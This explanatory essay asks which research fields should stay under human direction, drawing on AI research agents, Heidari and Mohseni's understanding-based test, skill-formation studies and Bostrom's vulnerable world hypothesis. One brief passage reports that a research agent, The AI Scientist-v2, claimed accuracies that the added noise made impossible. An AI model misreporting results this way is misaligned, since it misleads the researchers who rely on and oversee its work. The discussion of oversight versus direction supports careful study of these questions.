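# Which fields of innovation should stay under human direction, and how the line could be decided

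## What does it mean for a field of innovation to be human-directed?

In human-directed research, accountable people choose the goals, approve the consequential steps and decide what to do with the results. Until recently the term was redundant, because only people could do these things. Machines gradually took over parts of the work. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts Adam, a robot system for yeast genetics that he helped to build, as the first machine to find new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Its successors include AI research agents, which plan and carry out research tasks over many steps with little human input. Most current agents run on large language models and can search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, and analyse data.

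Societies must therefore decide, as earlier generations did not have to, in which fields people should keep directing research even where an AI system could do it faster or better. A "field" here may be as broad as biology or as narrow as one kind of experiment on one kind of virus. Philosophers and scientists have begun to argue for keeping people in charge, and *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) builds a framework on human understanding and human direction. Weighing such arguments first requires a clear account of what it means for people to direct a field.

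### Four decisions in any project

A research project involves at least four decisions, and different parties can take each of them. Consider a laboratory that wants a better battery.

- **The goal.** Someone decides to look for a cheaper battery and not a lighter one, or to work on batteries at all.
- **The method.** Someone decides whether to screen known salts by simulation or to synthesise new ones, and what to compare them with.
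- **The actions in the world.** Someone decides to heat a reactive compound in a furnace, to order the materials, to ship a prototype.
- **The meaning and use of the result.** Someone decides whether a gain in ten test cells supports a general claim, and whether to license the design to a carmaker or to a maker of missiles.

In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same boundaries for human authority. Their proposed research system, BLAZE, leaves people in charge of objectives, ethical questions, experimental risks and final conclusions. The list doesn't include method, which seems to be the decision researchers are most willing to give up.

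The last of the four is easy to underrate. Most results need interpretation, even when their meaning seems obvious. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that when systems generate hypotheses ready for the laboratory, readers may mistake a testable idea for a broad discovery unless someone states exactly which claim the evidence supports.

### Who takes each decision

Most proposed scales of autonomy for research automation have five or six levels, but distinguishing four arrangements is enough for deciding which fields to reserve for human direction.

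| Arrangement | Goal | Method | Actions in the world | Meaning and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person using tools | Person | Person, drawing on what the tool computes | Person | Person |
| Human direction with delegated execution | Person | AI system, within limits that people set | AI system or people; people approve the consequential steps | AI system analyses; people judge the finding and decide its use |
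| Human oversight of goals an AI system chose | AI system | AI system | AI system; people can stop it | AI system; people can correct or block it |
| No human role | AI system | AI system | AI system | AI system |

A tool can be far better than its user at part of the job. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs from Krenn's group that design physics experiments no human physicist had managed to find. Laboratories have built many of these designs, and people usually need weeks to work out why one succeeds. Krenn's group still poses the question and judges the answer, so this still counts as people using tools, though it stretches that description.

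Delegation means handing a research decision or task to an AI system. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes how extensive delegation works day to day. The researcher brings an idea and a plan covering goals, measures of success, constraints and failed attempts. The agent then works for hours or days. The researcher no longer does most of the work but still directs it by occasionally reading the agent's report, changing the priorities and revising the plan.

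In the next arrangement, the AI system picks the goal. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a mathematics and search model, uses this to distinguish its two highest levels of autonomy. At the lower one, the system works independently toward objectives that people defined, and at the higher one it also identifies the objectives. The team placed none of its own tasks at the higher level, although agents ran experiments and deployment largely on their own. A project can also cross this boundary partway through. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a system called SAGA can revise its goal when intermediate results suggest that the original one was unproductive. If nobody has to approve the revision, the project continues toward a goal that the system chose, though people chose the original.

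Research with no human role is still hypothetical. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes fully autonomous agents in its classification but notes that none are in operation yet. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) treats its upper levels as targets and finds that people steer and verify most current work.

### Direction and oversight, reservation and prohibition

Human direction means that accountable people choose the goals of research, approve its consequential steps and decide how to use its results. Of the four decisions, only the method can be mostly delegated under human direction. Human oversight means that people watch a system and can stop or correct it, whether or not they chose its goals. Public debate tends to use "human oversight" for any arrangement with a person nearby, which is too broad.

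Suppose a drug company lets an agent pick which diseases to study, and assigns a scientist to watch the experiments and halt any that look dangerous. The company has human oversight but not human direction, because nobody there decided that these diseases mattered more than others. The scientist can stop a harmful project but cannot put a neglected disease on the agenda. If people at the company instead chose the disease, approved each animal study and decided whether to start clinical trials, the company would have human direction, even if the agent did everything in between. Approval counts as neither oversight nor direction if the person giving it lacks the time, knowledge or power to refuse.

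The other two terms apply to whole fields. A reserved domain is a field in which AI may assist but humans must direct the research. A prohibited domain is one in which neither humans nor AI may do the research.

Experiments on human subjects are a plausible field to reserve for human direction. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports on Carl, an AI system that the company Autoscience Institute built to do AI research. A co-founder told the magazine that the standards built into Carl rule out the use of human subjects, while human scientists continue to run such studies. The company set this limit itself, and it excludes Carl entirely. A law that reserved the field would be looser. It would let an agent help design a trial or analyse its data, as long as accountable people chose the trial's purpose, approved what happened to the participants and decided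 what followed from the outcome.

Biological weapons are the standard example of prohibition. States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop them, and the promise applies whether a person or a machine does the work. Even this prohibition has an unclear boundary, because the convention permits work on the same organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes.

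Reserving a field for human direction slows research because projects must wait for people, while prohibiting the field means giving up its findings. Research in all other fields may be delegated. People may still direct it, but no rule requires them to.

### One project, decision by decision

The arrangements are harder to tell apart in a laboratory than in a table. Robin, a system from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, is a useful test because its makers published a detailed account of who did what. It coordinates three specialised agents. Two search and summarise the literature, and the third, Finch, analyses data. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes using the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

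People set the goal by giving Robin the name of a disease to start from. In written instructions, the team narrowed the goal further by asking Robin to propose tests on cultured cells, preferably simple and quick ones, and then to propose drugs that were commercially available and new to the disease.

Most of the method came from Robin. It drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms behind the disease and a laboratory test for each, and a language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked strategy was to boost phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, which means making a layer of cells at the back of the eye better at swallowing and clearing debris. After reviewing about 400 papers on that strategy, Robin listed and ranked 30 existing drug candidates.

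But people had shaped the ranking beforehand. Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and the team used their choices to produce the judge's instructions. With those instructions, an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. People also made the practical decisions. They tested the top five candidates in the laboratory. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads, which they already had. They took the doses from the literature, using the highest where several were reported.

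Humans did all the physical work. Researchers grew the cells, gave them a drug for an hour, added the beads, waited three hours and measured how much the cells had swallowed. Robin could outline an experiment but could not write a protocol precise enough to carry out. After the first round, it recommended sequencing the RNA of cells treated with one promising compound, Y-27632, and people ran that experiment too. Finch's analysis pointed to a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin then generated a second list of drugs. The team tested ten, and ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, performed best.

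The researchers and Robin shared the work of interpretation. The researchers uploaded the data and told Robin what type of analysis to run. Finch did the analysis, though Ghareeb and colleagues concede that it relied heavily on prompts from domain experts. Finch estimated the effect of ripasudil at 7.5 times the control, while a human analysis of the same experiment estimated it at 1.75 times. Both found an increase, but the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to fund a trial. The human analyst subtracted background signal, which Finch did not, but that signal was minimal and seems too small to explain a fourfold gap.

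People also decided when to stop the cycle, which runs until a person is satisfied with a candidate, and what to claim about the result. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, they described a "novel treatment", which is a strong claim for a result in cultured cells. But in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the makers accepted that the drug needs further validation before it counts as a viable treatment. *Nature* published a later version of the work in May 2026. According to FutureHouse, that version adds validation in primary human cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

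In FutureHouse's own announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues wrote that people carried out the physical experiments while the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". This understates what people did. They chose the disease, wrote the criteria, trained the judge's preferences, altered the test, set the doses and checked the numbers. Robin did much of the thinking that a drug-repurposing project needs, but people still directed the project and delegated its execution. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, describes Robin and similar systems as retaining human expert oversight, which is true but also understates the human part.

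Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, compares them in simulated debates and refines the winners. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Scientists set the goal and confined the system to a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists then read its 30 top-ranked proposals and chose five by their own criteria, such as action on several disease pathways at once. People tested the five on cancer cell lines, and three inhibited the cells. The oncologists had more control over the method than Robin's team, which took the top of the machine's list.

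In a further test, the Google team asked Co-Scientist for entirely new candidates "without oversight", meaning that the system received no expert feedback or outside data while it worked. People still wrote the request, and experts picked three drugs to test, one of which, KIRA6, had a marked effect. "Without oversight" can therefore describe one stage of a project that people direct from beginning to end.

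Nature Asia reported in May 2026 that both teams see a scientist as always in the loop. That describes their intent, but little in the technology guarantees it. Gottweis and colleagues look forward to connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories in a closed, autonomous cycle of hypothesis and experiment, and the self-driving laboratories that King describes already select and run physical experiments within a set domain. A designer could also let a system choose which disease to study by leaving out the step where a person enters one.

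At present, the people who build and buy these systems decide how much human direction to keep, one project at a time. A society considering whether to make that choice for them would need to ask which fields to reserve for human direction and who should decide.

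## Why keep people in charge of research that AI does better?

The most obvious reason to keep people in charge of research is that AI systems make mistakes. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2, a research agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, on data to which they had added noise. According to Undark, the agent reported accuracies of 95 and sometimes 100 percent, which the noise made impossible. But models improve, and this reason for human control weakens as they make fewer mistakes.

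Hoda Heidari, a machine learning researcher, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon, looked for a reason to keep people in charge that would still hold as AI improves. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, they assume that AI already does the central work of science more efficiently than people, with fewer mistakes and less bias. If people should lead research even then, they should certainly lead it now. The assumption is only about competence and leaves open whether AI systems would act on human values.

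### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI does the core tasks of science better than people do.
2. One indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values.
3. Knowledge that merely exists somewhere, or that people can merely use, does not meet that aim.
4. So better performance does not settle who should do research. People may delegate to AI whatever they can delegate without eroding their understanding or their control over its ends.

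To support the third premise, Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. If people asked it for a vaccine, they would get one, and they should use it. But nobody could say why the vaccine worked, or continue the work if the oracle disappeared.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A person can know something on another's word, but must grasp it themselves to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into the ability to explain a claim and its limits, the ability to challenge and if necessary reject it, and the ability to keep doing the work without depending on a particular AI system. "Collective" means that nobody has to understand everything, as long as the human members of the community understand all of it between them. "Durable" means that each generation of researchers passes these abilities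 to the next, which takes more than an archive of results.

They give three reasons to care about understanding. It is valuable in itself, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. It is also useful, because a community that understands its theories and tools can foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including those of AI systems. And a society needs it to govern itself, since people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

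These reasons would not persuade everyone equally. A patient waiting for a drug has little reason to care that understanding is valuable in itself. The usefulness of understanding is easier to defend to someone who pays for research, but Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would count for less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and aligned with human aims. Self-government would matter just as much in that case, though it supports human control over goals more directly than human comprehension of every result.

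A reader can also reject the second premise. The philosopher Alexander Bird defends an influential view that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, and that each correct result is progress whether or not anyone can explain it. Heidari and Mohseni side with another philosopher, Dellsén, who holds that science progresses when people understand more. Measuring AI performance won't settle this dispute, because it is about what science is for.

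### A test for delegation

From these premises, Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test. The first part, understanding, lets researchers hand a task to AI only if their community could still explain, defend and argue against the results without AI's help, and would keep the skills to do so. The second part, direction, requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. Stakeholders, meaning human institutions and the communities that research affects, have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers have it over hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

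Applied to the phases of a project, the test gives these defaults, which each field can adapt:

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Propose questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses, gives reasons and can reject the proposals |
| Method | Suggest and criticise methods | Researchers adopt only methods they understand |
| Investigation | Much of the work in some fields, little in others | Beginners do the work themselves until they are competent |
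| Validation | Reproduce results, test code, find and fix errors | Researchers understand any correction that changes a result |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | Researchers decide what results mean, and a named author answers for each conclusion |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A named human reviewer judges the central argument |

The test is stricter about method than human direction alone, which would let an agent choose the method. Heidari and Mohseni object to letting the agent choose, arguing that researchers cannot check a method they do not understand, and that young researchers learn a subject partly by searching for a method.

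Nobody can see whether a researcher really chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one an AI system ranked first. So Heidari and Mohseni rely on what colleagues can check, such as whether an author can defend the work without AI in an examination or a reply to reviewers. They also want the person accountable for a decision to have real authority to say no, because otherwise approval becomes rubber-stamping.

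Their own paper shows how much delegation this standard allows. Heidari discloses that she wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. But the wording of the two-part test began with suggestions from Anthropic's Claude, which also identified four of the main objections and drafted several later passages for her to edit. The paper's standard allows an AI system to help word a limit on AI, provided that the human authors can explain and defend the wording.

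### Who decides what is worth knowing

The part about direction draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). As Heidari and Mohseni present his account, whether a scientific question is significant depends on human interests, not on the facts alone. Biologists can find out how a childhood cancer spreads and how a blight kills wheat, but those findings don't determine which problem deserves the next grant. For Kitcher, the people affected decide that by deliberating.

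Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should choose research questions even if an AI system knew everyone's values perfectly. They grant that such a system might serve the public better than scientists and funders, who now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, and they would welcome systems that gather preferences and propose agendas. But they deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered. A patient group might persuade a funder that living well with a disease matters as much as surviving it, and both might leave the discussion wanting something that neither had wanted before. They compare the choice to an election, where even a perfect forecast of the winner could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

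The analogy also exposes a weakness in current practice. If authority comes from deliberation, a choice is not legitimate just because a human made it. A small committee that picks projects in private has little claim to represent the public, and a system that surveyed the public might have more. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that more people should take part. They would reserve full deliberation for research priorities and the meaning of major findings, and let people delegate many routine choices.

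King adds a practical reason to give people other than the owners of AI a say in research. If private companies control the most capable AI scientists, they may direct research towards profitable products and away from neglected diseases, environmental protection or fundamental knowledge. He wants affected communities to help decide research objectives, particularly where experiments may put them at risk.

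### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics is a good test of the argument, because a computer can check that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in mathematics and theoretical computer science written by an internal model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Many came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI cautioned that results without Lean versions could contain errors.

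Heidari and Mohseni use the release to distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is one that researchers have checked by methods their community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that people can also explain, defend and contest. A mathematician who follows a machine's proof line by line may learn that a theorem holds without learning why. To understand the proof, mathematicians would have to identify its key ideas, criticise them, reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems.

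Many mathematicians consider human understanding the point of their work. William Thurston argued in 1994 that proofs exist to give people understanding, not simply to certify theorems. According to Heidari and Mohseni, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (Alper, Barany et al., 2026) also bases its norms for AI on the value of understanding.

Yet scientists have long relied on things they could not work out for themselves. Most physicists could not derive the theory behind their own instruments, and hardly anyone who uses statistical software could do its calculations by hand. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. Mathematicians argued over whether this counted as a proof but eventually accepted it.

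Heidari and Mohseni reply that people had designed the strategy of the four-colour proof and could understand the strategy and the program. A proof from an AI system may have no strategy that any human understands. When people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it required usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. AI differs because it can take over the task, along with the checking and criticism, without anyone keeping that understanding. However, the four-colour proof shows that a field can continue despite a partial gap in understanding.

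To manage the gap, Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and whether their arguments depend on results that nobody can explain. Funders would pay for explaining such findings, and institutions would give researchers credit for it. Researchers would start with findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

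OpenAI's release seems to meet this standard only in part. Open publication and machine-checkable proofs help mathematicians absorb the results, but under the standard, work also shouldn't be released faster than they can examine it. The recommendations are meant for researchers and their institutions, and Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that AI companies are not bound by a scientific community's norms in the same way.

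### Narrower topics and weaker skills

There are also empirical reasons for caution. Scientists who rely on the same AI tools may converge on the same questions. If they delegate too much to those tools, the next generation of scientists may never learn to check the results.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in 2026, looked for convergence in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dated 1980 to 2025. The team trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957. They used another model to place papers in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, then measured how wide a region samples of papers covered. At the median, AI papers covered a region 4.63 percent narrower than other papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were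 also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that researchers crowded around popular results without building on each other's work.

Individual scientists had good career reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

A contraction of under 5 percent is modest, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it. Much of the concentration seems to occur because areas rich in data attract AI methods, and most of the record predates large language models. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also finds that research adopting AI scores higher on novelty and citations, though how researchers adopt it matters a great deal. Both findings could be true, because papers can combine ideas in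 new ways while clustering in fewer areas. Heidari and Mohseni accept that more capable systems might reverse the narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. They treat the narrowing as a reason for caution now, and base their case for people choosing research questions on the argument about priorities.

Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 for other teams. That could matter for durability, since junior scientists learn much of their craft by doing the work.

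Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, as PPC Land reports. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unassisted group's score, though accounts of the trial often call it "17% lower". The assisted group did not finish significantly faster. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

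In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) compares this trial with others that had different results. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students access to a mathematics tutor built on GPT-4. Students with the ordinary version did 48 percent better than the control group in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice and not detectably worse in the exam. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

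These trials also did not follow scientists through a career. They support a fairly modest rule that beginners should not let AI do the work they are trying to learn. Heidari and Mohseni go further and want early-career researchers to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent, though they do not object to AI as a tutor.

Some scientists already limit their own use of AI. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. An early-career biologist described limiting AI use while acquiring skills to teach to future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing. Ai2 found that the scientists' trust in agents depended on validation, privacy, objectivity,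 accountability and transparency, so accuracy alone would not earn it. Some were excited about faster progress, while others worried about whether human scientists would have a role in the future. Interviews with 17 people from Ai2's existing network cannot show how common these views are, and Ai2 itself builds AI tools for science. But they do suggest that some working scientists, as well as philosophers, worry about losing human understanding.

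### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to keeping people in charge is that patients will die while researchers work to understand the science. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and research run by AI could find a cure two years before research led by people. Insisting on human leadership would then lead to 200,000 more deaths. Those patients would not have agreed to die so that others could understand the cure, and many of them would surely have preferred one that nobody could explain.

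Medicine has often accepted useful results without a full explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. *Starting at Go* points out that X-rays transformed medicine long before physicists could explain them with quantum mechanics. Insisting on comprehension may also mean giving up more discoveries in the future. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), Hector Zenil, who led a review of autonomous discovery, expects that people may have to choose between discoveries they can comprehend and letting machines pursue research that people cannot fully understand.

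Heidari and Mohseni answer that their framework governs what is recorded as scientifically understood, not which treatments doctors may use. If a drug found by an AI system works in clinical trials, patients can have it immediately, and it is recorded as verified but not yet understood. They add that using what nobody understands has its own drawback, because people lose the ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. In the extreme case, they argue, human survival depends on having people who can repair or replace the systems that keep everyone alive.

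There is some historical support for explaining results after they are found. Kepler's laws predicted the orbits of the planets accurately, but *Starting at Go* argues that the laws' full power emerged only when Newton extracted the principles of mechanics from them.

Sometimes the research itself may be too urgent for people to keep up with it. Heidari and Mohseni would then let researchers hand both investigation and interpretation entirely to AI, on four conditions:

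- The stakes are exceptional.
- The stakeholders or their legitimate representatives decide on the suspension through a democratic process.
- They disclose it.
- The results get priority for later understanding.

Only the understanding part of the test lapses. The direction part stays in force.

These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. Heidari and Mohseni admit that resources used to explain a treatment that already works can't be used to find the next one. The word "exceptional" is also a problem, because cancer and malaria kill enormous numbers of people in every ordinary year. Counting them as exceptional would extend the exception to much of medicine, but if they are excluded, the delay would harm patients every year. Democratic decisions also take time, which an outbreak may not allow, so a society that wanted to use the exception would do well to agree on its terms beforehand.

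### Is dependence on AI anything new?

No scientist checks everything that a result depends on. A biologist trusts a statistician, who trusts the people who wrote the software. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) notes that philosophers usually explain this reliance as trust between people who can answer for their work. Even the makers of many AI systems don't fully understand what those systems have learned, so scientists who rely on them have no such person to trust.

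Ortmann thinks this is too much to ask. In *Of opaque oracles* (2025), he uses the example of AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that scientists do not need to trust anyone to understand its inner workings. They need good empirical evidence that it is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy researchers who have done the evaluations properly. Zakharova, another philosopher, goes further and argues that AlphaFold's predictions can count as scientific knowledge if scientists integrate them properly into their collective work, however opaque the predictions are.

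Scientists have largely behaved as if they can hand work over to AI provided they can still check it. *Scientific slop* observes that researchers around the world adopted AlphaFold without any ethics panel asking whether people should keep the task. But they protested when Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, because this threatened reproducibility.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but reply that science also aims at understanding. When a biologist relies on a statistician, the statistician has the understanding the biologist lacks, and others can question the statistician and hold them accountable. When nobody understands an AI system's output, the whole community lacks that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni do not refute Ortmann's account of when reliance is justified, but they disagree with Ortmann about whether justified reliance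 is enough.

Much depends on Ortmann's phrase about a given context. Researchers could compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures they had already worked out by experiment. But an agent that picks new questions and methods can quickly move into kinds of work on which nobody has tested it, and the practical case for having people who understand the research is strongest there.

Another way to close the gap is to count AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that what they understand becomes part of what the community understands. Heidari and Mohseni do not rule this out, and communities have changed their minds before about who belongs and who can bear responsibility. But AI systems currently have no reputation at stake when they make claims, and their colleagues cannot sanction them. Even if that changed, people could not explain or contest what was done in their name if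 only the AI systems understood it.

### Reform science, or keep agents out of it

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue for developing AI scientists, though they want people to keep much the same role as Heidari and Mohseni do. They think science has too little capacity to process information and to generate and test hypotheses. Human intuition has had remarkable successes but has explored only a small part of the range of possible theories, and teams of AI agents could search far more of it. Members of the group built a prototype, Denario. When asked to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity physically consistent, Denario identified them on its own.

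They suggest that most published research extends or recombines what scientists already know, and that machines could do this on an industrial scale. People would decide which possibilities matter, create new ways of framing problems and take responsibility for the direction of research. On this view, human direction would not have to slow science, because researchers would spend their time on the decisions that only they should make.

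Jimenez and colleagues expect journals to struggle with large numbers of plausible papers, and methods to become more alike when many groups query the same models. They also worry that people will stop acquiring expertise, and they want explicit limits on agents that can start physical experiments. They propose redesigning journals, funding and training around verification and accountability, and rewarding understanding over volume.

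This programme is attractive but has two weak points. It relies partly on the belief that the great conceptual leaps will remain human, which is the kind of assumption that Heidari and Mohseni avoid. If AI systems learned to make those leaps, part of the reason for this division of labour would disappear. The programme also needs institutions to change about as fast as the technology. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that policy discussions often lag behind it, and if reform comes late, science will face the flood of papers without the protection the programme is meant to provide.

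Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine at Northwestern University, argues in Newsday against building autonomous research tools at all. He would reverse the usual "human in the loop" arrangement, so that people do the research and AI verifies and strengthens it. He also doubts the promised benefits. Discoveries improve health, he says, only when they serve human values, on which people disagree. He adds that claims of lower cost often leave out energy, maintenance and the people who check the output. On climate change, he thinks the world already has enough evidence and plans, and needs policies.

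His reply is persuasive about climate change, where politics holds up progress more than ignorance does, but it does not help someone with an untreatable disease. Several of his complaints, such as low-quality output and safeguards that users can bypass, concern current systems and would matter less if AI became as good as Heidari and Mohseni assume. His best point would still hold even then. People whose only job is to verify what machines produce become an add-on to science and may eventually lose control over what counts as science.

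Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has a more personal version of this worry. He told Undark that he welcomes tools that make people better at science, but that "Automating ourselves out of the process is terrible". In *Where we're at*, Togelius (2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a paper on AI for games in his own style. He told it to come up with the idea, run the experiments and keep going until it had finished. Researchers like Togelius have an interest in keeping work they enjoy. The public has no duty to fund that work for their sake, but it does have an interest in keeping enough people who can tell whether the results are any good.

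### Decisions in every field

Under Heidari and Mohseni's test, people choose the questions and judge what the findings mean whatever the field, in cosmology as in vaccine research. Fields differ in how much of the remaining work researchers can hand over. Someone reviewing a well-organised literature can automate the search, because most of the understanding comes from putting the studies together. An ethnographer cannot send an AI system to do the fieldwork without changing the research, because the relationship with the participants is the method.

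A society that adopted only this test would therefore have no list of reserved domains. It would leave the same few decisions to people in every field, and would not have to define where biology ends and chemistry begins. But under this test, a bad choice of question in number theory would count much the same as one in virology, although the first wastes computing time and the second could start an epidemic. Heidari and Mohseni ask researchers to start by explaining the findings whose possible failures are most serious, but that happens after the research is done. Placing an entire field under stricter rules from the outset would need another justification, such as the harm the research itself could cause.

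## What criteria would pick out the fields to reserve?

Writers on technology, power and democracy have suggested reasons to reserve a field besides the harm its research could cause. People may be unable to spot errors in time. The work may alter the systems that do or check research, give a few people too much power, or raise questions of value on which people deeply disagree. People may also lose the ability to take control of the field back from AI.

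Each criterion has to pick out work that could go badly wrong and that human direction would make less likely to do so. Human direction doesn't make a very dangerous field safer if people would run it worse than an AI system, or if the danger comes from the people themselves.

### Severe and irreversible harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone who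 wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

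One criterion is whether society could recover from a mistake in the field. The argument is that societies usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes with it, so when a mistake could be unrecoverable, someone accountable has to decide beforehand whether the work should go ahead. Research that makes pathogens spread more easily meets this criterion. Battery chemistry does not, because a bad experiment may burn down a laboratory, but the researchers can rebuild it.

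A society can reserve a particular line of work because of what that work could do, without believing that the world is becoming more vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it is in his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or hacking, and it is fair to ask for such data. He also worries that very unlikely but extreme scenarios make a bad basis for policy.

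Severity can mislead as a criterion because people may treat fear of a technology as evidence of how dangerous it is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that decisions on energy technologies have sometimes been justified as precautionary when politics and existing perceptions of risk arguably drove them. Stirling (2016), who defends precaution, puts more blame on the way power influences regulation than on precaution itself.

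Choosing fields by severity may also pick out some where human direction does not reduce the danger. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the harm comes from people acting on their own motives: a terrorist with a simple weapon, a state that gains by striking first, or millions of polluters who each do a little damage. People who direct research can decline to look for a dangerous method, but once it is known, they can do little through research to stop anyone from using it. Bostrom would discourage everyone from working on laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bombs easier to build, and this is closer to prohibiting a field than to reserving it for human direction.

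### Errors that nobody can see in time

In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new thermonuclear bomb, tested under the name Castle Bravo, would explode with a force of about 6 megatons of TNT, and at most 8. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two main forms of lithium would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed even more, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

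Bostrom compares this with an earlier calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated, correctly, that it would not. If the atmosphere could have ignited, and the reason had been as easy to overlook as the second form of lithium, the first nuclear test in 1945 would have ended life on Earth.

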